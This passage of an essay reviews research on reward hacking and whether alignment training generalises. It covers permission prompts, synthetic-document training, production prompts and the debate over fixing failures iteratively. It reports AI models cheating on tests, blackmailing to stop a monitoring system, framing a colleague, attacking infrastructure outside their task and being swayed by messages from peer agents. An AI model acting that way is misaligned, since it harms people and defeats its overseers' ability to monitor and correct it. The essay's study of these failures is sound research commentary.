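Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the test in an open-source environment with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems, made their tests incorrect and gave the model hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test could run. They trained the model with DeepSeek's group method, five times for each condition. They then measured misalignment in ten ways, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

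Without permission to hack, the model became more misaligned as it learned to do so. When the prompt included a sentence saying that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never had. Training in a repaired version of the environment prevented the hacking and also kept misalignment low. Repair is therefore better where developers know about a loophole, while permission may limit the damage from loopholes they have missed.

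The results do not all agree. Golechha and colleagues, whose work Jose and Stastny discuss, found no measurable benefit from permission prompts in the models they tested. Common interventions can also hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts, according to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026). If a permission prompt has tied bad behaviour to a particular kind of instruction, a similar instruction from a user might bring the behaviour back.

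Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether the same idea would work without a prompt, which would help if someone else later trained the model on tasks the original developer did not control. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. Afterwards the model expressed this view consistently, even in debates and under prompts designed to shake it. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents or a permission prompt. The average scores of its individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

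In a control experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that later learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. A developer who only asked the model about its beliefs would have thought the original documents had worked.

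### Does alignment training generalise?

Jose and Stastny's result seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the benefits of documents survived reinforcement learning. The results may differ because of what the later training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues used environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reward encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas Jose and Stastny's environment rewarded cheating. The models and documents also differed, so researchers would need to test this explanation directly by giving one model the same documents and then training copies of it on sound and exploitable tasks. Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of similar alignment training often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

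Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was the judgement of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models. It is a general assessment with no measured rate, so it does not overturn Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. But the team had spent part of the year investigating real incidents that fictional blackmail tests do not cover, including exploits against real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

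The two accounts also overlap, since Kutasov and colleagues independently found that training on test-like cases did not carry over to other situations. They disagree mainly about how reliable the better methods are. Anthropic says it has used those methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that broke into real companies' systems during its security tests. That supports Lindsey's assessment, although nobody has trained the same model without the methods to check whether it would have behaved worse.

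### The production prompt

Changing an agent's context is much quicker than retraining it. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Such attempts could be more than 100 times less frequent with the system prompt and software OpenAI uses in its products than with the shorter, generic prompts it uses for research models. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. The production prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

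This is good news for users of those products, but it is less reassuring about the model itself. The weights are the same under both prompts, so training had not removed the tendency to attack outside systems. If one set of instructions can reduce the attempts a hundredfold, a different context might increase them again. In July, a two-letter message from another agent changed an agent's judgment about what it was allowed to do. A customer who builds an agent with a different prompt and different software may not get the same protection.

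OpenAI also gives only the ratio, not the rates themselves. A hundredfold reduction would leave 20 attempted attacks in 10,000 runs if the model's rate under the research prompt was 20 percent, but only one if that rate was 1 percent. Because the prompt and the software changed together, outsiders cannot tell which made the difference.

To test how robust the improvement is, researchers could keep the production prompt and add the pressures present in July, such as an impossible task, a very long run and messages from other agents. They could also reword the prompt, or remove it partway through. If the rate stayed low throughout, that would suggest the model had a stable tendency to respect limits, while a jump would show that the protection depended on particular text. OpenAI says it is building training environments to teach models to stay within their task despite exposed credentials or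 persuasive peers, and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It has not published results for these either.

### Fixing failures as they appear

Researchers who have seen much the same evidence disagree about whether developers can keep the gap small by repeatedly finding and correcting failures. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, written before the July attack, sets out the optimistic case. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models pick up a good understanding of human values from pre-training text. He also thinks developers can learn from repeated failures, because capabilities have improved smoothly and a single new model is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was first author of the 2018 paper on reward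 modelling, likewise thinks safeguards can develop step by step along with the models.

Leike cautions, however, that developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman, and that the problem still has to be solved, even if it is solvable.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) provides the strongest recent support for working this way. The company had Claude read the literature, propose training methods and data, and try them on other models, one kind of failure at a time. Claude improved the models' scores on public benchmarks for all ten kinds it tried, including privacy violations, without reducing their capabilities. If AI systems can do this work, developers can run the cycle much faster. But Anthropic notes that the audits are only proxies for real misalignment, and that it did not test whether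 the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Both limits matter because, as Kutasov and colleagues' results show, a fix can nearly eliminate a failure on one test and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

To make the optimistic case, Leike and Garriga-Alonso would have to show that failure rates fall from one model generation to the next on tests that nobody used to develop the fixes, and that the rates stay low after further reinforcement learning. They would also need results on work that people cannot easily check, because fixing a failure requires noticing it. Noticing can take time even with current models. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the improvised message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise its significance until after the July attack.

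### Is the gap structural?

Critics of this approach doubt that fixing one failure after another addresses the cause. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing some development after the attack and investing in safeguards, but does not see how it can solve the challenges ahead while it treats alignment as a practical engineering problem. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. He told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

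Calling the gap "structural" can mean two things, which need different evidence. The first is that some gap will always exist between a finite set of checks and what people want. Wang and Huang proved this for their model of a trained agent, and few researchers would dispute it for real agents, but the gap could still be small enough to do little harm. The second is that the gap will stay dangerous, or grow, as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang's conjecture that graders cannot keep up with capable agents is a claim of this second kind. So is Nayebi's conclusion that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, if it means harmful hacking, but neither claim follows from the theorems.

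Those who hold the second claim would have to show that known fixes fail predictably as capability rises. They could train a series of increasingly capable models with the same remedies and the same grading effort, then measure the harm on tasks not used to develop the remedies. If harm kept increasing even when developers put more effort into grading for each new model, the claim would have strong support. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating among five models, which counts slightly against a simple version of the claim. However, those models also differed in training, and none was in the superhuman range that worries Hubinger and Greenblatt.

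### Narrow metrics and general models

In an essay for Social Europe, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies build their models. Reinforcement learning optimizes for narrow measures such as user approval and benchmark scores, and each new round changes the weights of an entire general model. Acemoglu suspects that this produces a kind of overfitting, in which the model gains one capability and its behaviour elsewhere changes unpredictably. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. He wants simpler metrics that are harder to game, and applications confined to one field, such as legal work, with metrics calibrated to that field.

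The experiments with bad car advice and the spread of ChatGPT's goblins support part of his diagnosis, because both showed narrow training changing a model's behaviour elsewhere. If a company used a model only for car repair, any effect of the training on the model's financial advice would matter much less.

His remedy is less effective when the metric used within the field is flawed. The CoastRunners agent only had to race boats and was scored on a simple metric, points, yet it circled the lagoon instead of finishing the race. A legal model rewarded for finding supporting cases might learn to invent them, and confining it to law would not prevent this. A simpler metric may be easier to check, but it may also leave out more of what people want, as a punctuality bonus would for Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor.

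Acemoglu presents his account as a suspicion, because he thinks the models are too complex for anyone to know for sure. Researchers could still test it directly by training separate copies of one pre-trained model for law, programming and medicine, and another copy on all three in turn, using the same metrics. His account predicts that the copy trained on all three would misbehave more in each field than the specialist for that field. If the specialists cheated just as often at their own work, the fault would lie with the metrics rather than the model's generality. To justify confined applications, he would also have to show that they can do the work people now give to general agents, much of which crosses the boundaries between fields.
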